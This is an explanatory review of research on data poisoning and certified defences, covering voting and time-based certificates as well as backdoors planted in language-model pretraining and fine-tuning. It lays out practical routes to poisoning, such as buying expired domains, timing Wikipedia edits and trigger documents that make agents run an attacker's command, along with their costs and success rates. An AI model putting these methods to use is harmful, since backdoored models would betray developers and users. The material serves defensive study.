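Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study models that learn a sequence of tasks. The attacker knows the current model and data and corrupts some of the tasks. The learner's defence is regularisation that limits how far each task can move the model. Hu and Duan ask whether the learner's excess error still shrinks to zero as the number of tasks grows.

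| Tasks attacked | Corruption per attack | Average of the corruption | Guarantee of convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | bounded | not zero | none |
| A constant share | unbounded | any | none |
| A finite number | unbounded | any | yes |
| A constant share | bounded | zero | yes |

"Bounded" here means that the budget per attack grows more slowly than the number of tasks. The negative results mean that for some problems no defence of this kind can guarantee convergence, partly because a consistent shift in the data looks the same as a real change in the task. The damage can still be limited without convergence. In the one-dimensional mean estimator, an attacker with a 5% share keeps the error near 0.05 forever, but the certificate still limits how large the error can get.

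When the attacker corrupts only a finite number of tasks, the defender has to identify them. A large update may come from an attack or from an honest task that repairs the effect of an earlier attack. Hu and Duan's test combines the last two updates to cancel the influence of all earlier tasks. The learner then rejects the tasks that the test flags.

An attacker can sometimes do serious harm without adapting during training. In *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, the attacker could poison only one task, but standard image corruptions were enough to damage both what the model had already learned and its ability to learn new tasks.

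Some certificates for ordinary training may cover attackers who are more adaptive than their threat models suggest. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* describes methods that compute, at every training step, a region containing all the models the attacker could have produced. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) takes this approach against an attacker who knows the data, the starting model and the training settings. If each step accounts for every corruption permitted, starting from any model in the region, the certificate also covers an attacker who chooses the corruption after seeing the model. This holds only if the corruption in each batch is limited and the honest data don't depend on the model.

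For preference data, where people mark which of two answers they prefer, recent defences assume a fixed data set. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) defends a common method of training language models directly on such pairs. It relies on the fact that flipping a pair's label changes the pair's contribution to the training step by an amount that doesn't depend on the current model, so an attacker who watches training learns nothing new about how much a given flip will change the step. The defence removes the most influential pairs or gives them less weight.

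Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, certify the text a model generates. They split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each, and let the models vote on every token (a word or piece of a word). If 60 of 100 models vote for one token and 35 for the runner-up, an attacker has to corrupt at least 13 models to change the result. For models trained on preferences, they certified stretches of eight tokens. Judged by their certificates, preference training was considerably less secure than training on example answers.

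Their proof assumes that changing a single data point gives the attacker full control of the model trained on the part of the data containing it. An attacker who adapts during training can't do more than that, so the certificate should still hold as long as the honest data stay the same. They may not stay the same when a company keeps collecting preferences, because people then rate answers from the current model. If the voting models jointly write those answers, one successful corruption can change the honest ratings that every part receives later. Training each model only on ratings of its own answers would keep the parts separate.

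## Limiting the attack by calendar time

Ghitu and Wicker's certificate for generated text is based on counting how many voting models an attacker must corrupt. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, had proved this kind of guarantee for classifiers, with a limit on the number of points the attacker inserts or deletes. Wang and Feizi kept the vote but let the attacker insert and delete any number of points during a limited period.

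### From votes to a number of points

Like Ghitu and Wicker's method, Deep Partition Aggregation trains one model on each of $k$ separate parts of the training set and combines their predictions by vote. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns each point into a number, decides which part a point goes to. This number must depend only on the point itself, because if the defender assigned points to the parts in rotation, inserting one point at the front would move every later point to a different part.

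For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values. They also sort the points within each part and fix the random seed for training, so training on a part the attacker hasn't touched produces exactly the same model as it would without the attack.

One inserted or deleted point therefore changes at most one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. If the winner $c$ has $N_c$ votes and a rival $c'$ has $N_{c'}$, the rival can't win as long as the number of insertions and deletions is at most

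$$\left\lfloor\frac{N_c-N_{c'}-t}{2}\right\rfloor ,$$

where $t$ is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The certificate is the smallest of these values over all rivals. Suppose 30 of 50 models vote for the winner and 14 for the runner-up. Eight changes can bring the vote to 22–22, so the prediction withstands eight changes if the winner also wins ties, and seven if it doesn't. Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of the class with the lower number.

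A replacement can count as two changes here, as it does in symmetric distance, because the old point and the new one may belong to different parts. If both belong to the same part, only one model changes, but an attacker who designs the new point can usually make it fall in a different part.

| Data set | Models | Changes tolerated (median) | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
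| MNIST (digits) | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |

The third column gives the largest attack for which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified. Using more models raises the highest possible certificate, which is $k/2$, but leaves each model with less data. With 3,000 models on MNIST, each learns from about 20 images, and the vote stays accurate because the digits are easy to classify. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 models lowers both the accuracy and the certificate.

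Levine and Feizi obtain much larger certificates against an attacker who can only change labels. They assign each image to a part without looking at its label, so a changed label affects only one model. Because the attacker can't change the images, all the models can also share features learned from the whole unlabelled set. On CIFAR-10, the median certificate rises from 9 insertions or deletions to 392 label changes, at 89% accuracy.

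The guarantee doesn't depend on recognising poisoned data. This is valuable because most training-time defences still do little against poisoned samples that look statistically normal, according to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), although the papers it cites for this date from 2021 and 2022. Voting also protects against backdoor attacks, in which the attacker adds a trigger pattern to the test input, as long as the trigger wouldn't work on models trained on clean data, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023).

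There may also be little room to increase the number of poisoned examples a defence can withstand. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the most efficient learner needs $q$ training examples to get a test case right, no learner with $N$ training examples can withstand more than about $N/q$ poisoned ones. If this is true, Deep Partition Aggregation with the most efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

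### Earliness and duration

A guarantee against nine changes among 50,000 images is of little use if the attacker can easily supply a thousand. Wang and Feizi argue that such an attacker can quickly overwhelm any defence that relies on a limit on the number of poisoned data points. Adding data to past months is harder, so they use timestamps that record each data point's birth date. They assume that the attacker can't forge these timestamps or change a data point after its birth date.

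Divide time into periods, such as months, and call the latest one $T$. Now compare the data set that the operator collected with the one he would have collected without the attack. Suppose the earliest point that the attacker inserted or removed dates from period $s$, and the latest from period $e$. Then

$$\text{earliness}=T-s+1,\qquad \text{duration}=e-s+1 .$$

For example, if an attack ran from March through May and data collection ended in December, its earliness is ten months and its duration is three months. The two are equal if the attack continues until data collection ends.

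During the attack period, the attacker may insert any number of points and remove any number of benign ones, but he can't change any points from outside it. This threat model therefore allows replacements as freely as additions, as long as both the old and the new point date from the attack period.

A calendar limit does not protect a learner if data from one period can affect the whole model. If the centroid detector uses average-out with a window of 1,000 points and updates after every request, 100,000 attack requests in one night move its centre by 100 radii. The defender needs a learner that predicts by vote, with each period able to affect only some of the votes.

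### Voting across periods

Wang and Feizi call their defence temporal aggregation. Each model trains on $b$ consecutive periods of data, and the $k$ most recent models vote. With monthly periods and $b=6$, for example, one model trains on data from January to June and the next on data from February to July. When a month ends, the operator trains one new model and drops the oldest.

To count the models an attack can affect, we label each model by the last period in its training data. Model $j$ is then trained on periods $j-b+1$ to $j$.

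If the attack has earliness $\tau$, all the altered data date from the last $\tau$ periods, $T-\tau+1$ to $T$. A model whose training data end before period $T-\tau+1$ is not trained on any altered data. Only the models labelled $T-\tau+1$ to $T$ can change, so the attack affects at most $\tau$ models, however many periods each one covers.

Now suppose the attack has duration $\tau$, starts in period $s$ and ends in period $s+\tau-1$. Model $j$ has seen some of the altered data only if it ends no earlier than $s$ and begins no later than $s+\tau-1$. That means

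$$s\le j\le s+\tau+b-2 ,$$

so at most $\tau+b-1$ models can have changed. The extra $b-1$ are those that the operator trained after the attack ended but on data that still included part of it. An attack that is still going on at time $T$ has no such later models, which is why the limit for earliness doesn't depend on $b$.

The same vote count as before gives the certificate. Suppose $k=24$, $b=6$, and all 24 models agree. If 12 of them switch to one other class, the vote is tied 12–12. If the original class wins the tie, the prediction withstands an earliness of 12 periods, or a duration of 7, since $7+6-1=12$. If the other class wins the tie, these figures drop to 11 and 6.

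The guarantee against long attacks weakens quickly when the models disagree. If the vote is 18 to 6, an attacker can force a tie by changing six votes. If the original prediction wins the tie, it withstands an earliness of six periods but a duration of only one. Otherwise, it doesn't withstand even a single poisoned period at an arbitrary time in the past.

With $b=1$, the limits for duration and earliness would be the same, but each model would have only a sixth as much data. *Improved Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* makes a similar trade-off without timestamps. Its method splits the data into many small parts and uses each part in several larger, overlapping training sets, so each model gets more data but a single poisoned point can affect several models.

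Once an attack stops, temporal aggregation recovers on a known schedule, much like the centroid detector with the oldest-out rule. With $k=24$ and $b=6$, the first model trained without poisoned data has a training window that ends six months after the attack. After 18 months, 13 of the 24 voting models are clean, enough to decide the vote if they agree. After 29 months, all 24 are clean, however long the attack lasted.

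### The test on news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested the defence on classifying news headlines by topic, using 191,939 headlines from 71 months. The test imitates an operator who collects data continuously and regularly deploys an updated model, so each model classifies headlines newer than its training data.

The baseline, a classifier without the defence, was right on 54.09% of the headlines, so the task is hard even without an attack. A certificate guarantees only that an attacker can't change a prediction, and that prediction may still be wrong.

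With 24 models, each trained on one month of data, the certificates reached 8 to 11 months of earliness and 6 to 9 months of duration. By the simple vote count, a six-month certificate requires a lead of 12 votes, such as 18–6, and a nine-month certificate requires a lead of 18, such as 21–3.

That count gives the same limit for both measures when each model covers one month. The guarantees can still differ, partly because the defender knows that an attack of limited earliness can affect only the newest models. Suppose the vote is 15–9 and the six newest models all voted for the runner-up. An attack that began six months ago gains nothing, because those models already vote as the attacker wants. One that began nine months ago can change at most three votes, which makes a 12–12 tie, so the prediction withstands nine months of earliness if it wins ties. But an attack of limited duration can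 change the votes of four consecutive older models that all chose the winner, so the guarantee for duration is only three months.

The data set averages about 2,700 headlines a month. Replacing every headline in eight average months would change about 21,600 headlines, or 11% of the data set, and the attacker could add millions more without affecting the guarantee. A count-based certificate would have to tolerate a symmetric distance of at least 43,200 to cover this attack. The time-based certificate is therefore far stronger than a count-based one against a large, short attack.

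The drawback is that the defence can't make full use of the data. With one month of data per model, each model learns from about 2,700 headlines, and all 24 together use about 65,000, roughly a third of those available by the end. Raising $b$ to 6 would give each model about 16,000 headlines but shorten the guaranteed duration by five months. Older headlines may be less useful because the news changes, so the loss of accuracy is probably smaller than you'd expect from these numbers. Accuracy would fall more in a subject where old examples stay useful.

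### Objections to voting defences

Ooi, in a student project at Imperial College London, objects that certificates for single predictions often overestimate the attacker because they allow a new budget for every test case. Levine and Feizi acknowledge this when they explain their results. An attacker with a budget of nine points may be able to change the prediction for one image by corrupting one group of models, and the prediction for another image by corrupting a different group, but can't necessarily change both at once.

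The objection is weaker when the limit is on earliness. All attacks that began at most $\tau$ months ago affect the same $\tau$ models, whichever prediction the attacker wants to change. Since he can put anything into their data, he may be able to make them wrong about many test cases at once. When the limit is on duration, however, he must choose one stretch of time, and the worst stretch for one headline may be harmless for another.

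*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* groups partitioning with other defences that either fail against new attacks or don't apply to training in general. The first criticism doesn't apply to Deep Partition Aggregation, whose proof covers every attack within the budget, known or not. The second is fairer, because someone who wants to train one large model on all the data can't use a vote of small models. The paper instead certifies standard, unmodified training.

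However, that certificate and the one in *Abstract Gradient Training* limit the number of points the attacker can alter, and Bose and colleagues limit the attacker's share of the stream. An attacker who can send unlimited points for a month may exceed all three limits, but temporal aggregation can still tolerate the attack.

### Backdated data and edited pages

The guarantee depends on where the timestamps come from. A blog post dated 2015 may have gone online yesterday. If the operator relies on the dates pages display, an attacker can backdate new poisoned pages across the whole history and affect every model in the vote. The operator should instead record when their own system first collected each item.

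A team starting a new project that downloads a large dataset today has only one collection date for all of it, so it can't divide the data into trustworthy periods. The team needs dated copies from someone who was already collecting, such as a web archive, and has to trust the dates on those copies.

Small errors in the dates do limited damage. If an attacker can backdate his points by up to $g$ periods, an attack of earliness $\tau$ affects at most the models that an attack of earliness $\tau+g$ could affect without backdating, and the same holds for duration. In the example with $k=24$, $b=6$ and a unanimous vote, backdating by up to two months lowers the guaranteed earliness from 12 months to 10 and the guaranteed duration from 7 to 5.

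If a crawler instead finds poisoned pages up to $g$ periods after they appear, the attack seems to last up to $g$ periods longer but not to begin any earlier, so only the guarantee for duration shrinks.

Edited pages are harder to date. Some data sets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents again, so the date an address was first listed doesn't show when its current contents were written. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* describes an attacker who buys some of the web domains that a training set is collected from and puts bad data on them. This attacker can change data that has an old date, which Wang and Feizi's threat model rules out.

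A common remedy is to store a digital fingerprint of each page and discard pages that no longer match it. This prevents replacement, but an attacker who owns old pages can still get them deleted by changing them. The certificate doesn't cover deletions outside the attack period either, because a model trained on the remaining pages could vote differently.

An operator can avoid the problem by storing the contents at the time of collection or by keeping the trained models. Editing a page in 2026 can't affect a model that was trained at the end of June 2024 and never retrained. An operator who relies on stored models has to protect them from tampering, and must have been running the system for at least as long as the guarantee requires. Retraining an old model after a request to delete someone's data would also give whoever makes such requests some influence over that model.

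The certificate covers only the training that the operator has separated by period, so any parts the models share need the same protection. If all 24 models use features from one pretrained network, poisoned data in that network's training set could affect every vote.

### The patient attacker

A calendar limit makes the attacker wait, but waiting can take little effort. Someone who owns a website can publish a few poisoned pages every month and do nothing in between. If the defense uses 24 models, each trained on one month of data, the attacker exceeds any guarantee after 13 months. The models may still withstand the attack in practice, since a few pages among thousands don't necessarily corrupt a model, but the certificate no longer proves that they will.

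Overlapping training periods make patience more effective. By definition, the duration runs from the first altered point to the last, even if the attacker was idle for most of that time. What matters for the vote is how many models the altered months reach. If the attacker is active in $r$ separate bursts with a total length of $L$ months, he affects at most

$$L+r(b-1)$$

models. With $b=1$, he needs 13 active months to affect a majority of 24 models, whether or not those months are consecutive. With $b=6$, three active months are enough. If they are six months apart, each reaches a different group of six models, 18 in all.

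An operator can't directly limit how long an attack lasts the way he can limit the number of requests from an account. But he can try to shorten the time before someone discovers it. If regular audits would expose any attack within six months, then an undiscovered attack has an earliness of at most six months, and the certificate for six months applies. This guarantee is only as reliable as the audits, which are most likely to miss a slow attack with few points.

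Counting points helps against that kind of attack, so the operator could combine the two limits. Suppose he collects data for 24 months, splits each month into ten parts with a hash function, and trains one model on each part, for 240 models in total. An attacker who inserts or deletes $M$ points within $\tau$ months can affect at most $M$ models, and also at most $10\tau$. If all the models agree and their prediction wins ties, an attacker must insert or delete at least 121 points, spread over at least 13 months, to change it. But each model would have only a tenth of a month's data, or about 270 headlines in Wang and Feizi's test, so this is practical only where the operator has much more data or the task needs few examples.

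## Which limit fits the training data of large models

Limiting both the attacker's points and the number of months an attack lasts takes more data than most operators have. Developers of large language models have enough, but they collect most of it from web pages that strangers write and edit. A limit on the attacker is therefore useful to these developers only if a stranger would find it hard to exceed.

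### How poisoned data gets into web-scale collections

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an outsider could get data into such a collection. One way, as in ServiceNow's example, is to buy web domains and serve new images from them. This works on image collections that contain only web addresses and captions. Their maintainers don't distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Some of the listed domains have always expired by the time a user downloads the collection, so an attacker can buy them.

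This attack replaces images the maintainer saw. The attacker chooses which ones to replace, but only from domains he can buy, and he can't change the captions. The attack also adds images to what users would otherwise download today, because an expired domain no longer serves any. A certificate for added data can therefore cover this attack if it treats the images still online as the clean data, but it wouldn't cover an attacker who takes over a working site.

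The other way exploits Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when a snapshot would copy a given article. A malicious edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if an editor reverts it within minutes, as often happens. If the edit only inserts text, the attack counts as addition, and all of it can take place within a single day.

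Both attacks can reach a large amount of data with few resources. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for $60 a year. For English Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles. This figure is less certain, because they made no edits and ignored the rate limits and bans that a real attacker would face. On the other hand, they allowed the attacker only one attempt per article.

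To test the domain attack, Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on a local copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total. They chose images that had captions suited to the attack and were on domains an attacker could have bought for $1,000. The model misclassified a chosen picture as intended in 60% of the tests. When the aim was to get a harmless picture flagged as indecent, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. They found no signs that anyone had already used the attack on the two collections they checked.

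After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six collections published a digital fingerprint of each image. Carlini and colleagues also added a fingerprint check to the download program behind about three quarters of the requests they had observed. But resizing an image changes its fingerprint. Of 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their fingerprints. A user who enforces the check loses the other 1.8 million images that are still online.

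For Wikipedia, the paper proposes copying articles into each snapshot in random order, or delaying the snapshot's release while trusted moderators correct it. It estimates that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

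### Share of the data or number of documents

Early experiments on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text from a large corpus, described attacks by the share of training data they poisoned. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) mostly used 0.1%. They considered this realistic because an attacker could poison about 0.27% of their source corpus by editing Wikipedia alone, which made up 4.3% of the corpus.

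"Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens. In its simplest attack, the model produces gibberish whenever a string chosen by the attacker appears in the prompt. This worked with as little as 0.001% of the data, or one million tokens. The experiment can't show whether success depends on the share of poisoned tokens or their number, because every model trained on the same amount of data. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the attacker would need 100 million poisoned tokens if the share matters, but still only one million if the number does.

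Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two. They trained 72 models from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, so larger models got more data. At each size, they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish.

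| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained with 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The larger models might have made up for the smaller share of poisoned documents by learning faster, so Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of data, and got the same result.

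The experiments used three widely spaced numbers of poisoned documents, so the threshold may still grow slowly with the amount of training data. One hundred documents were too few even in the smallest run, with 6 billion tokens, while 250 were enough in the largest, with 260 billion. The number needed therefore grew by less than a factor of 2.5 while the data grew 43-fold. If success depended on the poisoned share of the data, the largest run would have required more than 4,300 documents.

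They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised data set. For Llama-3.1-8B, which they fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests, they fitted the attack's success rate to

$$0.86\,n^{-0.86^{M}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the data set and $M$ the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a success rate of 50% takes about 17 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 20 among 100,000. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit equally well, so it is only a summary of the range they tested.

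### Why more clean data does not dilute a trigger

The attacker's share mattered for the centroid detector and under malicious noise because the poisoned points had to offset honest ones. But a trigger never occurs in honest data, so the attacker has no honest examples of it to offset and only has to supply enough examples for the model to learn the association.

The fine-tuning experiment on Llama fits this explanation. In each poisoned example, the model complied with a harmful request containing the trigger. Souly and colleagues paired each of these with an example in which the model refused a harmful request without the trigger, and they varied only the amount of harmless instruction data. The experiment shows that adding unrelated data doesn't weaken the attack, but it doesn't test whether adding many more refusals would.

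If the explanation is right, the attacker's share should matter again when honest data covers the same subject as the poison. One attack that Zhang and colleagues tested needs no trigger and makes the model favour a product or repeat a false fact whenever anyone asks. The poison has to compete with other text about that product or fact, so more honest text should make the attack harder. The tests of this attack used a fixed amount of data, so this remains a guess. For general damage to performance, *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) derives the increase in a model's loss on clean data as a function of the poisoning rate, which is a share.

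The share can also determine whether a triggered attack stays hidden. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, using an attack that makes the model secretly call a software tool. The model never learned the behaviour reliably from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. The attack often succeeded with about 1,000 or more. But the model needed at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones to learn to call the tool only after the trigger. With that many clean examples, 31 of the 36 successful attacks made the model call the tool on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

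### Harder behaviours need more poison

The figure of 250 documents applies to making a model produce gibberish, which is about the easiest behaviour to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this result doesn't prove that so few documents could make a leading model steal data. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more poisoned documents.

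Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent runs the attacker's command when the trigger appears. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent ran the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts.

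| Behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, pretraining (Souly and colleagues) | 250 | every model up to 13 billion parameters |
| Answering in German, fine-tuning (Souly and colleagues) | 50–90 | over 80% of prompts |
| Secret tool call, fine-tuning (*SilentCall*) | about 1,000 | common among runs |
| Attacker's command, pretraining (Hu and colleagues) | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts |
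| Attacker's command, pretraining (Hu and colleagues) | about 500,000 | 20% of prompts |

The last two rows each come from a single run of a 4-billion-parameter model. An intermediate run with about 50,000 documents reached only 0.8%, less than the run with 2,500, so the low figures are mostly noise. They still suggest that using ten times as many documents as the gibberish experiment had little effect on this behaviour.

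The trigger and the wording of the poisoned documents mattered more than their number. With the same 0.1% of the data poisoned, attack success at this model size ranged from zero to 92.7%. The highest figure came from a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests. Developers therefore can't treat any single number of documents as the danger level for all attacks.

Larger models were also easier to poison. The success rate of the most effective version of the attack rose from 13.1% with 600 million parameters to 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. All three models trained on 100 billion tokens, so this increase comes from model size. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the data grew as well.

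### What the best possible defence could tolerate

A nearly constant number seems to conflict with the Lethal Dose Conjecture. Under the conjecture, the best defence can tolerate about $N/q$ poisoned examples, where $N$ is the size of the training set and $q$ is the number of clean examples that the most efficient learner needs, so the tolerable number grows in proportion to $N$. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* states the conjecture for one test input at a time. It covers only learners that use their training data, since a learner that always gives the same answer can't be poisoned. The conjecture is that, for every such learner, an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data can make it no better than guessing on the test input, using on average at most a constant times $N/q$ insertions and removals.

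Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely inputs, and none of their labels can be inferred from the others. A learner needs on the order of 1,000 examples before it is likely to have seen a particular input. In a training set of 100,000, that input appears about 100 times, so the attacker has to tamper with about 100 examples to hide its label. In a training set of a million, that number rises to about 1,000.

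The paper proves the conjecture for this case and for two others, including classes whose data are normally distributed with equal spread. It also gives a general reason to expect the relation. If two possible distributions require different answers and lie a total variation distance $\delta$ apart, a learner needs at least about $1/\delta$ clean examples to tell them apart. An attacker can make a sample from one look like a sample from the other by changing about $\delta N$ points. As $\delta$ shrinks, the learner therefore needs more clean data and the attacker needs to change fewer points.

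The results of Souly and colleagues are consistent with this, because the conjecture sets an upper limit on how many poisoned examples any learner can tolerate, and ordinary training may tolerate far fewer. Refuting the conjecture would require a learner that tolerates far more than $N/q$ poisoned examples.

A defence based on voting could tolerate more poisoned documents as the training data grows. Suppose a developer splits a trillion tokens into 1,000 separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on the output. An attacker who adds 250 documents can affect at most 250 models, and the other 750 can outvote them if they agree. With ten times the data and parts of the same size, there would be 10,000 models, and the vote could tolerate ten times as many added documents. Ordinary training on all the data has no such protection. However, voting would produce much worse text,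 because each model would learn from only a billion tokens, a sixth of the data in the smallest run by Souly and colleagues.

Models that learn from fewer examples therefore help both attackers and defenders. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, so they pick up the poison despite its smaller share. Under the conjecture, the same ability lowers $q$ and raises the amount of poison the best defence can tolerate. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* tested this on Deep Partition Aggregation by adding altered copies of the images to each model's training data, which helped the models learn more from the same images. At similar accuracy, the number of training-data changes the defence was certified to withstand doubled for CIFAR-10 and more than tripled for a set of traffic signs.

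The conjecture allows the attacker a separate attack for each test input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that this overestimates the power of attacks meant to damage a model's performance in general, because there may be no single set of poisoned data that can affect all the inputs. This objection is weaker for attacks that use a trigger, because the same few documents can affect every prompt that contains the trigger.

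### Poison early, late or throughout training

A calendar limit depends on keeping data from different periods separate, and a developer who shuffles ten years of web pages before pretraining mixes them. Poison from an attack that lasted one afternoon is then spread throughout training. Shuffling protected the centroid detector by breaking up bursts of attack points, but a language model may learn more from poison that is spread out.

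Souly and colleagues found evidence of this in Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters. They continued training it from saved intermediate versions and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. This took more poisoned examples when they were packed more densely into each batch. Each batch updates the model only once, and the researchers suspect that the number of successive updates on poisoned data matters as well as the number of examples. Similarly, the same number of points moved the centroid detector further when the attacker spread them over more retrainings.

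The amount of clean training before the attack made little difference. Pythia received batches made up entirely of poisoned examples about a quarter of the way through its original training, halfway through, and almost at the end. With the size of the updates held constant, four batches were enough for the attack to succeed each time.

Later clean training slowly weakened the attack. After five poisoned batches near the end of pretraining, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean updates, so each further drop took longer than the last. The model quickly stopped reacting to strings that merely resembled the trigger. Poisoning early therefore weakens the attack somewhat but makes it harder to notice. In other runs, how fast the success rate fell depended on how the poison was arranged, but Souly and colleagues found no clear pattern.

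In fine-tuning, the order mattered more. When all the poisoned examples came first, later training on 100,000 clean examples removed nearly all of their effect. Putting them last worked well if there were at least 100, but failed when the updates shrank towards the end of training, as they do in many training schedules. Spreading them evenly worked best. Wang and Chaudhuri had found the same dependence on update size in much simpler learners.

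Clean data that contradicts the behaviour an attacker trained into a model removes that behaviour much faster than clean data in general. Souly and colleagues took a version of GPT-3.5 that answered in German after a trigger and trained it to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, similar training brought it almost to zero. They did not test whether backdoors survive a realistic version of the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

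The studies that did include such training had different results, perhaps because they tested different behaviours. Zhang and colleagues found that the attacks producing gibberish, leaked prompts and false beliefs survived it, while the attack that made the model comply with harmful requests did not. Of the four, only that last attack was directly opposed by the later training, which included examples of safe answers to harmful requests. Hu and colleagues found that their strongest attack succeeded 92.0% of the time after the first stage of clean training and 92.7% after the last. They suggest that the clean data taught the agent how to use its tools but never corrected what it had learned about the trigger.

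A developer can't easily supply that correction without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. Many developers now finish pretraining with a phase that gives more weight to high-quality data. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poison would survive that phase better or worse than it survived theirs.
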